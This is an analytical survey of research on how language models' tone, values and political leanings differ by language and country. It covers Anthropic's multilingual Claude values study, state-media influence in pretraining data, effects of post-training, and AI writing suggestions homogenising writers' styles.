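Most of the studies described so far tested models with prompts that researchers wrote. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 real conversations with Claude in 20 languages. Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. The study does not distinguish American from British users, but any study of those two groups in real conversations would face the same sampling and labelling problems.

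### From 339 values to four axes

The conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. In each, the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of language and model, across 20 languages and three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Anthropic has since released newer models.

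A "value" in this study is a quality that an answer expresses, such as encouragement, humility or accuracy. An earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), had identified 3,307 of them in Claude's answers. The new study reduced these to four numbers per conversation:

1. The researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339.
2. Claude read each conversation and marked every one of the 339 values as present or absent in the answers. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
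3. The researchers used statistics to remove the differences that the task, the topic and the user's values could explain.
4. A program looked for values that tend to appear together and values that tend to replace each other. Answers marked "warm" were often also marked "encouraging" but less often "rigorous", so these values define an axis with warmth at one end and rigour at the other.
5. Each conversation received a position on each axis, depending on which values it contained. The average position of all the conversations in a language is that language's position.

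| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages furthest towards each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty; results orientation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Languages differed most on the second and fourth axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humour and praised users' ideas more. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality.

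### How much the axes show

The article's text ranks the languages without stating the size of the gaps, so it doesn't show whether Hindi answers are much or only slightly warmer than English ones. It does give sizes for the three models, including 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.10 towards rigour for Opus 4.6. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be further towards warmth than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 58% of the time. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations.

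The text describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leaned most towards rigour, which seems inconsistent with the other model results. The sample drew equally on the three models, so their positions should average to about zero. That would put Opus 4.7 at only 0.07 towards rigour, behind Opus 4.6.

The languages at the top and bottom of the ranking are unlikely to be there by chance. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so the standard error of its average is about 0.008 standard deviations. Even a gap of 0.03 between two languages would be statistically significant, although no user would notice it.

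The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations, and The Decoder specifies that this is 15% of what remains after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture just over 1%, so these axes reflect real patterns. But they leave out most of the variation, so two languages could differ clearly in irony or formality and still have the same position on all four axes.

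The position of English towards rigour is also relative to the average of the 20 languages, and it can result from more correction or less encouragement, so it doesn't mean that the English answers were cold. Even so, if the gushing tone that some users dislike in assistants came specifically from American English, one would expect English to be nearer the warm end.

### What the controls remove

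People use Claude for different things in different languages, and this alone could produce a difference in tone. Suppose that 60% of Hindi conversations ask for personal advice and 40% for feedback on work, while the English shares are 20% and 80%. Suppose also that, in every language, Claude is encouraging in 70% of its answers to requests for advice and 40% of its answers to requests for feedback. Claude would then be encouraging in 58% of its Hindi answers and 46% of its English ones, even though it treats the same request identically in both languages. Controlling for the task, by comparing advice with advice and feedback with feedback, would remove this 12-point gap.

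If people who write in Arabic are warmer and Claude responds in kind, controlling for the user's values also removes that part of the difference. This makes sense for testing whether Claude answers the same request differently in Arabic. But Arabic speakers still receive the warmer answers, so the controlled figures may understate how much users' experiences differ.

The controls can remove only the differences that the labels record. A conversation labelled "feedback on a business plan" might concern a student's exercise in one language and a loan application in another. Two users can express the same values, one much more formally than the other. Users may also differ across languages, and Anthropic lists age, profession and region among the factors that might affect Claude's answers. Someone in Delhi who writes to Claude in Hindi may have a different job from a neighbour who writes in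 English.

### Claude as the labeller

Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations and those of two closely related models. Claude models wrote all the answers, so a preference for Claude models' writing would not create differences between languages. The greater risk is that Sonnet 4.6 applies the labels differently in different languages. For example, Hindi has a respectful form of "you", and a labeller might count its routine use as warmth. The same doubt applies to Żatuchin's sentiment classifier.

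The Decoder reports two checks: a manual review and a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation changes the language but keeps the content, so a labeller that rates the Hindi version as warmer is probably reacting to the language. The test is less informative about conversations that began in Hindi, because a translation may lack the polite formulas that Hindi speakers use. Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias.

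In *Values in the Wild*, human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This supports the general approach, but approving a suggested label is easier than choosing one independently, and the labels could be worse in one language even if the average is high. Bilingual readers could test the labels more rigorously by rating the original Hindi and English answers for warmth without seeing Claude's labels.

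The study also has no human baseline. Hindi-speaking advisers may be warmer than Russian-speaking ones, in which case Claude could be following a real convention, whether or not users want it to. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences but suggests that the amount and type of training data in each language may play a part.

### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

Asking the same questions in each language keeps differences between users from affecting the comparison. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests in Chinese and English to OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, identifies the versions as GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, which are now old.

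The tests covered social orientation and cognitive style. People with an independent orientation see themselves mainly as separate individuals, while those with an interdependent one see themselves mainly as members of a group. Analytic thinkers rely on formal logic and explain behaviour by a person's character, while holistic thinkers give more weight to context. Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. The difference extended to practical advice. MIT Sloan (2025), the business school where Lu works, gives the example of choosing a slogan for an insurance advertisement.

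These tests don't measure tone directly, and other researchers dispute the result. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 questions each. They ran larger versions on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, and found no overall effect of the prompt's language in any of their four main experiments.

| Experiment | Items per language | Models with a significant language effect |
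|---|---|---|
| Social orientation | 60 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Explaining behaviour by character or situation | 30 | ERNIE, GPT, Qwen |
| Intuitive or formal reasoning | 30 | None |
| Expected changes in relationships | 30 | GPT, Kimi |

That makes seven significant results in 32 tests, where chance alone would produce one or two. So the language probably had some effect, but an inconsistent one. GPT was sensitive to language in two experiments and ERNIE in one, and ERNIE also differed between languages in an additional task with pictures.

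The replication was also not exact. Sun and Wang wrote their own questions and prompts because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. They also required the models to justify every answer. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. This could hide the effect they were looking for, because the English prompt then also supplies the Chinese perspective. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined the critique, judging that it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

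A model's country of origin is no better a guide to its emotional tone. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared ERNIE 4.5 with GPT-4o in both languages. In text tasks, ERNIE expressed more emotion than GPT-4o, the opposite of what research on Chinese and American people would predict. Images from the Chinese and American systems did follow the expected pattern.

### Personality tests in several languages

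Other researchers have given models personality questionnaires written for people. A study in *Royal Society Open Science*, described in PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026) ("AI chatbots have different personalities in different languages"), tested five chatbots with a 60-question questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 3.5 and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, each took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese. Le Chat also took it in French. Several chatbots' answers suggested different personalities in different languages.

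Thirty repetitions can rule out random variation in the answers as the cause of a difference, but they can't show whether it comes from the language or the translation, since an oddly worded Chinese question is odd all 30 times. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, using GPT-4o and a questionnaire of 24 yes-or-no questions with four scales, each from 0 to 6. They used the published versions in six languages, then replaced the five non-English ones with Google Translate versions.

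They conclude that the translation made little difference on most scales, but their figures show it can matter a great deal. With the published versions, GPT-4o scored 3.11 for neuroticism (a tendency to worry and have mood swings) in English and 2.79 in Spanish. With the Google translation, the Spanish score fell to 1.15. Changing the Spanish wording therefore had about five times as much effect as changing the language. Scores differed significantly in 10 of the 20 comparisons between a published version and a machine translation.

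A further experiment directly compared American and British English speakers as personas rather than users. GPT-4o answered the English questionnaire 100 times as a native speaker from each of five countries. The "lie" scale measures a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

| Persona | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country given | 3.05 | 3.11 | 4.80 |
| United Kingdom | 4.75 | 3.70 | 4.67 |
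| United States | 5.78 | 3.47 | 4.35 |
| Canada | 5.80 | 2.04 | 5.22 |
| Ireland | 5.94 | 3.27 | 4.38 |
| Australia | 5.97 | 1.05 | 4.87 |

The British persona was the least extraverted of the five, about a point below the American one. This matches the stereotype, and an earlier survey that Amidei and colleagues cite also found Americans more extraverted than Britons. But in that survey Canadians were about as extraverted as the British, while GPT-4o's Canadian persona scored almost the same as its American one. Amidei and colleagues don't report the human gap on the same scale, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o exaggerated the difference between Britons and Americans. The model's explanations tended to rely on stereotypes. For example, those for the British and Canadian personas referred more often to following social norms.

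It is also unclear what such scores measure, since a model that says yes to "Are you a talkative person?" doesn't necessarily write chatty emails. *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) questions the use of Big Five tests on language models. Amidei also concedes, in a press release from his university (UOC, *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*), that the scores "can't be treated as exact measures".

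### Similar advice in six languages

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages*, the journalist Piper (2025) found that the advice people receive changes little with the language. She had human translators put 15 questions based on the World Values Survey into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times in each language, including English.

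Most of the answers were very similar. When a user wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument, every model in every language told her it was not her fault, and they consistently suggested where to get help. The models also rejected favouring a son's education over a daughter's, even in languages whose speakers often disagree.

There were some exceptions. DeepSeek discouraged a user from attending a protest only when the question was in Chinese, and the models declined borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. Asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese, but tolerance and respect first in English. This difference may not be cultural, since DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect in Chinese. Piper warns against using culture to explain what is often random variation.

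She also noticed Claude reasoning in English before it answered in another language. If other models do the same, this could explain why the advice is so consistent. Tone could still differ, since a model can work out its advice in English and then phrase it more warmly in Hindi.

Piper's results are compatible with Anthropic's. She looked mainly at what the models recommended, while Anthropic's axes also measure how they said it. Her experiment was also less sensitive. She had 45 answers per model in each language, and reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 in each group. A person comparing a few answers would easily miss an effect of that size.

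### Separating the country from the language

A difference in Claude's tone between Hindi and English could come from the language or the country, because most people who write to Claude in Hindi are probably in India. Americans and Britons both write in English, so Claude should use the same tone with both if language is the whole explanation, but it may not if the country matters.

Anthropic could test this by examining English conversations from India. If their tone is close to that of English conversations from the United States, most of the difference is probably due to language. If it is closer to that of Hindi conversations, Claude is probably responding to something about the users or their country, which would make a difference between American and British users more plausible. The same analysis could compare Americans and Britons directly. With 5,000 conversations from each country,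 the standard error of the gap would be about 0.02 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.05 would be detectable. Users' locations would be an imperfect guide to nationality, because some Americans live in Britain.

Conversation records can't show which clue the model responds to, so finding out would also take an experiment. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) has a suitable design. It had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a personality test as an American or a South Korean, with each persona tested in both English and Korean to separate the effect of the country from that of the language. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries on all five traits, though its scores were generally too high and varied less than people's.

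A similar experiment on American and British English could vary the spelling instead of the language, and assign the country to the user instead of the model's persona. A user who mentions living in Leeds would send the same request once with "colour" and once with "color", and so would a user who mentions living in Denver. Comparing the replies would show whether their warmth depends on the spelling, the stated home or the combination. Fleisig and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment could not show this because its American and British messages differed in content.

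## Whether national leanings come from training text or from later tuning

Anthropic suggested that the training data in each language may partly explain why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in English, but did not test this. Researchers have tested the idea more directly for politics, by measuring how favourably models describe countries and their governments. Two studies from May 2026 reached opposite conclusions. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces pro-government answers to the text used in pretraining, while *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) concludes that such leanings originate in post-training. Neither study measured tone or compared American with British English, but the question matters for tone because a developer who wants to change how a model sounds needs to know which stage of training to change.

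### State-coordinated news in training text

Waight and colleagues chose China as their main case partly because its government's influence on the news can be traced. Central authorities send scripts to newspapers, and the newspapers print articles that follow the scripts closely. The researchers used 530,694 of these articles and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They call both collections "state-coordinated media".

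In their first study, they searched for this wording in CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages for pretraining. They compared documents by shared five-word sequences and counted a similarity of at least 0.2, on a 0-to-1 scale, as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

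This is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, according to the paper. That ratio compares wording found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official sites would leave most of this text in the corpus. This is also why a count by web address gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 118 million state media articles, extracted from another pretraining corpus by matching the addresses of known outlets. State media supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages, but far more in some languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%).

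State media never made up more than about 0.6% of the English pages. Within that group, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise after 2024 probably happened because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. The number of pages from those broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

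An open corpus may differ from the training data OpenAI and Anthropic use, so Waight and colleagues' second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in commercial models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media, gave each model the first ten words, and counted how often it completed the phrase almost exactly. The rates ranged from 3% to almost 10%, at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This wording was therefore very probably in the models' training data. But a memorized phrase does not show that a model's other answers have changed.

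### Extra pretraining on scripted news

The third study tested for such a change by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese. The researchers trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned all the saved versions on the same English example answers. GPT-4o then compared these versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning.

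After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. All three kinds of text raised the figure, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general, but scripted news raised it most. The percentage measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. One example suggests the difference could be large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

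Of the six studies, this one gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only the training text. It also shows that a leaning from pretraining can survive some fine-tuning. A commercial model might lose more of it, since its post-training involves much more than a set of English example answers. The scripted news also came last in pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

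The effect was strongest in Chinese and languages with similar scripts, extending to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. If commercial models work the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government when someone asks in Chinese.

### Answers in different languages

The fourth study found this pattern. GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and English, and the researchers translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. For those other countries, though, they often clearly favored one language's answers on individual questions.

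With another model as the judge, the figures for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear preference for either language. A fifth study found the same favour towards China when it used real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics. Four models answered 4,941 questions in the national language and in English. Answers in the national language favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom, as measured by a Reporters Without Borders index. For countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were similar to those in English or slightly less favourable.

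Waight and colleagues say this result is a correlation. The countries with the least press freedom include Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Pakistan, and those with the most include Norway, Denmark and Sweden. These groups also differ in wealth and in how much text their languages have online. A model that writes Turkmen badly may give vaguer answers, which a judge could mistake for favourable ones. Citizens who sincerely approve of their government would also produce favourable text without scripts.

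The researchers addressed part of this problem by asking models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern largely disappeared, so models are not simply more positive about every country when asked in Turkmen or Tajik. That check doesn't distinguish state control from sincere approval. Only the Llama 2 experiment addresses that distinction, and it covers only China.

Waight and colleagues repeated the memorization, Chinese-English and cross-country studies with the newest models available at publication, with similar results.

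### A forced choice between two countries

Bladon and Bent tested for the same kind of leaning before and after post-training by comparing the base and tuned versions of seven small open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each model read short invented incidents, each involving two of eight countries. In one incident, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace and is shot down. The first country calls the entry a navigation error, and the second calls it deliberate. The model was asked which country acted more justifiably and had to answer A or B.

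The researchers did not count the letters the models wrote. They read the probability that the model gave to each letter and calculated

favour towards China = log(probability of China's letter / probability of the other country's letter)

using the natural logarithm. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

Models often give more probability to whichever option comes first, so the researchers ran each incident in both orders and averaged the results. In a made-up example, a model gives A 60% and B 15% when China is option A, with the rest on other words. The log-odds for China are log(60/15), or 1.39. When China is option B, the model gives A 45% and B 30%, so the log-odds for China are log(30/45), or −0.41. The average is 0.49, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 for China.

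They also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should choose the other country when asked this. They kept the 31 of 79 incidents in which the preference usually reversed as expected. Loosening this rule to keep 75 incidents did not change the direction of the effects.

These are the results for the Chinese models in English, with the changes calculated before rounding:

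| Model and developer | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4, Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The base version of Qwen was close to neutral, although much of its training text was Chinese. The tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The paper's summary calls this an 18-fold shift, but the odds rose about 21-fold from the base model. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Of the seven models, all but Yi moved towards what Bladon and Bent count as the developer's side.

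### What the forced choice leaves open

If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the same direction 12.5% of the time. The result is therefore not significant by the usual standard, though it is in a test that also uses the size of the changes (p = 0.032). GLM's base version is also doubtful, because it had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models and Zhipu may already have trained it on example answers. Without GLM, five of six models moved in the same direction, and at least five would do so by chance about 22% of the time.

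"The developer's side" also overstates the Western results. Post-training moved those models' answers away from China, but not in a way that looks like loyalty to the developer's country. When asked in English, the tuned French model scored −1.46 on favour towards France. The Western models also preferred Indonesia, Canada and Australia to China more strongly than they preferred the United States to China.

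The main objection is that an even split between A and B in a base model could mean that the model has no preference, or that it has one but does not connect it to the letters. All the base models except Mistral's put at least 99% of their probability on A or B, so they had recognized the format. Bladon and Bent argue that the test must work on Qwen because it found such a strong preference in the tuned version. But this only shows that it works on the tuned version, and post-training may itself have taught Qwen to use the letters properly. They concede that in general they can't tell whether post-training creates a leaning or makes an existing one visible.

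Researchers could test the base models on incidents where one country is plainly in the wrong, such as an unprovoked attack on a hospital. If the models still split their probability evenly, we could learn little from their neutrality between China and Japan.

A strong preference between two answer letters may not appear in the text a user reads. Bladon and Bent also asked the tuned models to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen's log-odds fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its actual choices favoured China and the other country almost equally. GLM moved from nearly neutral to −2.47, clearly against China.

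### Conflicting results for prompts in Chinese

The two accounts also imply different effects of the question's language. If leanings come from training text, answers to questions in Chinese should reflect the Chinese text more. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, five of the seven tuned models favoured China more when asked in Chinese than in English, while the other two, Qwen and Baichuan, favoured it less. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

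The revised version of *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a much more consistent effect. It tested 11 commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on seven subjects of dispute between the United States and China. Each claim also appeared in reverse, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero. On a scale from −2 to 2, all 11 models were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Asking in Portuguese moved the answers by only 0.12 points, so most of the Mandarin effect doesn't come from merely using a language other than English.

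These results conflict less than they seem to. Bladon and Bent tested seven models, so their simple count could have been significant only if the result was unanimous. Their invented incidents also avoided subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, where the Chinese government's position is most distinctive, while Guey and colleagues asked about both. If the effect comes from training text about a subject, it should be weaker for an imaginary aircraft. Qwen's score in English was also so high that it had little room to rise.

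Bladon and Bent's figures for the base models support an effect of training text. All seven models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.32. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction less than 2% of the time. Bladon and Bent found no significant difference between this shift and the one in the tuned models (p = 0.66), but that comparison tests whether post-training strengthens the language effect, not whether the effect exists.

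This evidence is only suggestive, because the base versions of GLM and Mistral are unreliable and the result would not be statistically significant with the other five alone. The Chinese translations also imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style may have contributed to the shift.

### How both accounts can hold

The two studies mostly measure different things. Waight and colleagues compare the same model across languages, while Bladon and Bent compare stages of training in the same language. A model's answer could depend on both the language of the question and the developer's choices.

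Guey and colleagues' results fit this description. The developer's country and the language of the question had effects of almost the same size, and the two effects simply added together. If we apply the average language effect to both groups of models, and reverse the signs so that positive numbers favour China, we get approximately:

| | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Models from US companies | −0.54 | +0.30 |
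| Models from Chinese companies | +0.33 | +1.16 |

An American model asked in Mandarin is about as favourable to China as a Chinese model asked in English. Waight and colleagues also found that a model's developer strongly affects its answers. When both models used the same language, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did to 99% of their questions.

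We can't attribute the whole developer effect to post-training, because Chinese and American companies may also pretrain their models on different text. The language effect is easier to attribute to pretraining, since it appears in base models and Waight and colleagues produced a similar effect by adding text.

### How much cultural content each stage contains

If post-training creates national leanings, one might expect its data to contain a lot about countries. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets, including one typical dataset for each stage of training. The model marked content on topics such as food, holidays, social norms and stereotypes as cultural.

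| Stage | Share of samples with cultural content |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 12% |
| Preference training | 18% |
| Training on reasoning problems | 0.8% |

The paper describes a consistent decline, but the share is higher in preference training than in fine-tuning. For post-training data, the researchers also labelled only the user's request, not the answer. Requests are usually shorter than web pages, so they have less room to mention a holiday or a city, which exaggerates the drop after pretraining.

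Part of the drop comes from a change of subject, since mathematics makes up 42% of the labelled fine-tuning samples and almost none of the pretraining ones. If the fine-tuning data had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining data, its cultural share would be 26% instead of 12%, so the change of subject explains about 14 points of the 53-point drop. The rest occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share falls from 88% to 49%.

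Post-training can change national leanings even when little of its data is cultural, because it comes last and can shift a leaning as a side effect of teaching something else, such as when to refuse. Increasing the share of cultural content may not help much. When Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model further on only the samples with cultural content, its score on a social norms test rose by 0.2 points and its score on a mathematics test fell by 5. Keeping all the data and adding labels for culture, place and subject worked better, raising the social norms score by 8 points over the same training without labels.

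Tuning increased mentions of Japan in one study, and models showed a pull towards American answers in LocQA. These results also suggest that post-training can change a model's national leanings even when it includes little national content, though neither study measured favour towards a country.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Bladon and Bent propose testing a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish versions saved at successive points in training. This would show when a leaning appears and which step of post-training changes it most, but not whether that step created the leaning or brought out something from pretraining.

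To find that out, researchers would have to vary both stages. They could pretrain two copies of a small model on the same text, except that one also receives state media from some country. Two teams with different example answers and preferences would then tune both copies, producing four models. Here are invented results for favour towards that country, in log-odds:

| | Without state media | With state media |
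|---|---|---|
| Tuned by team 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Tuned by team 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In this example, state media adds 0.4 with team 1's tuning and 2.0 with team 2's. Team 2's tuning adds only 0.5 to the model without state media. If the two effects were independent, the bottom right figure would be 0.9 instead of 2.5, so most of the 2.5 requires both stages. A researcher who had only team 2's model and its base version might see the score jump after tuning and wrongly conclude that pretraining had contributed nothing.

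The measure has to work on base models too. The researchers could give each model a description of an incident and compare the probabilities it assigns to "China's response was measured" and "China's response was reckless" as the next sentence, instead of asking it to choose A or B. They would repeat this with another country's name. Nayeem and Rafiei used a similar comparison for spelling, and it worked on both base and tuned models.

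Web search should be off during the test, because it gives a model another source of national leanings. In Li and colleagues' experiment, four models answered questions about disputed territories after receiving articles from state media, with no change to their training. Articles from one country moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

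### From politics to tone

The judges in Waight and colleagues' studies chose the answer that reflected better on a country, its institutions or its leaders. They did not rate warmth, formality or irony. Favour towards a government is different from tone, because an answer can defend a government coldly or criticize it politely. A finding that training text makes a model more favourable to China therefore does not show that British text makes a model more reserved.

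Training text could still have a similar influence in other cases. Waight and colleagues expect an institution, whether or not it is a propaganda department, to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrasing, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. They found signs of such influence in a small study of national vaccination schedules.

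British institutions meet the last condition poorly, because English is neither scarce nor confined to Britain. When someone asks about China in Chinese, every word gives the model a strong clue to the country, but a British user's English may differ from an American's only in an occasional spelling such as "colour". The cross-country study left out both Britain and the United States for this reason. In Sahu and colleagues' sample of English pretraining text, 18.1% of the cultural samples with an identifiable place concerned the United States and 4.5% the United Kingdom. These figures count the places described, not the writers, but they suggest that a model has plenty of English material about both countries.

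A large British publisher with a consistent style could still affect what a model learns as British. Li and colleagues' dataset has 6.35 million English pages from British public media, presumably mostly from the BBC, and 15.7 million from American outlets. The American total is about 2.5 times the British one, but the American population is five times as large. A model may therefore learn British English from more broadcast news, relative to population, than American English. The effect on tone is probably small, because state and public media together make up less than 1% of the English pages.

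Post-training may well matter more for tone than for politics. Only a few preference examples concern China, but every example contains an answer with a tone, so the annotators' taste in tone can affect answers on any subject. Two studies have findings consistent with a large effect of post-training on style, though neither measured warmth. Milička and colleagues found that base models were often closest to British authors' style, and Nayeem and Rafiei found that bias against British spellings grew after post-training in all five model families they tested.

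Bladon and Bent's idea of a developer's side is hard to apply to this pair because their eight countries did not include Britain and none of their models came from a British company. They also tested invented countries, including "Bretherland", whose name was meant to sound English. Of the eight invented names, Qwen rated it lowest and Mistral rated it highest. This suggests that the sound of a name can affect a model's rating without any facts about the country, but the name doesn't distinguish Britain from America.

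Researchers could test tone directly with the same saved versions of OLMo. They would collect thank-you letters, complaints and refusals by British and American writers on matched subjects, and give each version the opening of each letter to continue, as Milička and colleagues did with British texts. Readers from both countries would then rate the continuations for warmth and formality.

If the base model's British and American letters differ as much as people's do, and the gap shrinks during preference training, post-training is reducing a difference the model had learned. If the base model shows no gap and the tuned one does, post-training is the more likely source. If the gap is already too large in the base model, the developer should first check which British and American texts went into pretraining.

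## Effects on writers, and when models should treat nationalities differently

A model's national leanings can also change what people write. Email programs and word processors now suggest endings for users' sentences, and a writer who accepts one takes on some of the model's wording and perhaps its tone. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all writing in English.

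### Indian and American writers

Each participant wrote at least 50 words on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o and could accept one with the tab key. The others wrote unaided. The suggestions had a Western slant, with pizza or sushi always the first food suggested and Christmas always the first festival. Even so, the Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%, and the model's text made up 53% of the Indian essays and 42% of the American ones.

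Both groups saved time. The average Indian essay took 180 seconds with suggestions and 278 without, a reduction of 35%. The average American essay took 161 seconds instead of 232, a reduction of about 30%. The two reductions did not differ significantly. The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans benefited more, on the basis of another measure:

productivity per suggestion = (words written / seconds taken) / suggestions accepted

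Americans scored higher on this measure, but it lowers the score of anyone who accepts a lot of suggestions. If two people both write 0.5 words per second, the one who accepts two suggestions scores 0.25 and the one who accepts five scores 0.10. The measure also counts a writer's overall speed rather than how much the suggestions increased it.

The paper also reports that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. The standard error of that difference is about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. It looked highly significant only because the researchers drew 100 random resamples of their data and treated them as 100 independent observations.

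To measure how alike the essays were, they converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's content and style. For two essays with embeddings *a* and *b*,

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Between Indian and American essays on the same topic, the average was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did. The table gives this rise, and the rises for other comparisons, in standard deviations.

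| Essays compared | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|
| Indian with Indian, both with suggestions | 0.26 |
| American with American, both with suggestions | 0.33 |
| Indian with American, both with suggestions | 0.44 |
| Indian with suggestions, American without | 0.22 |
| American with suggestions, Indian without | 0.12 |

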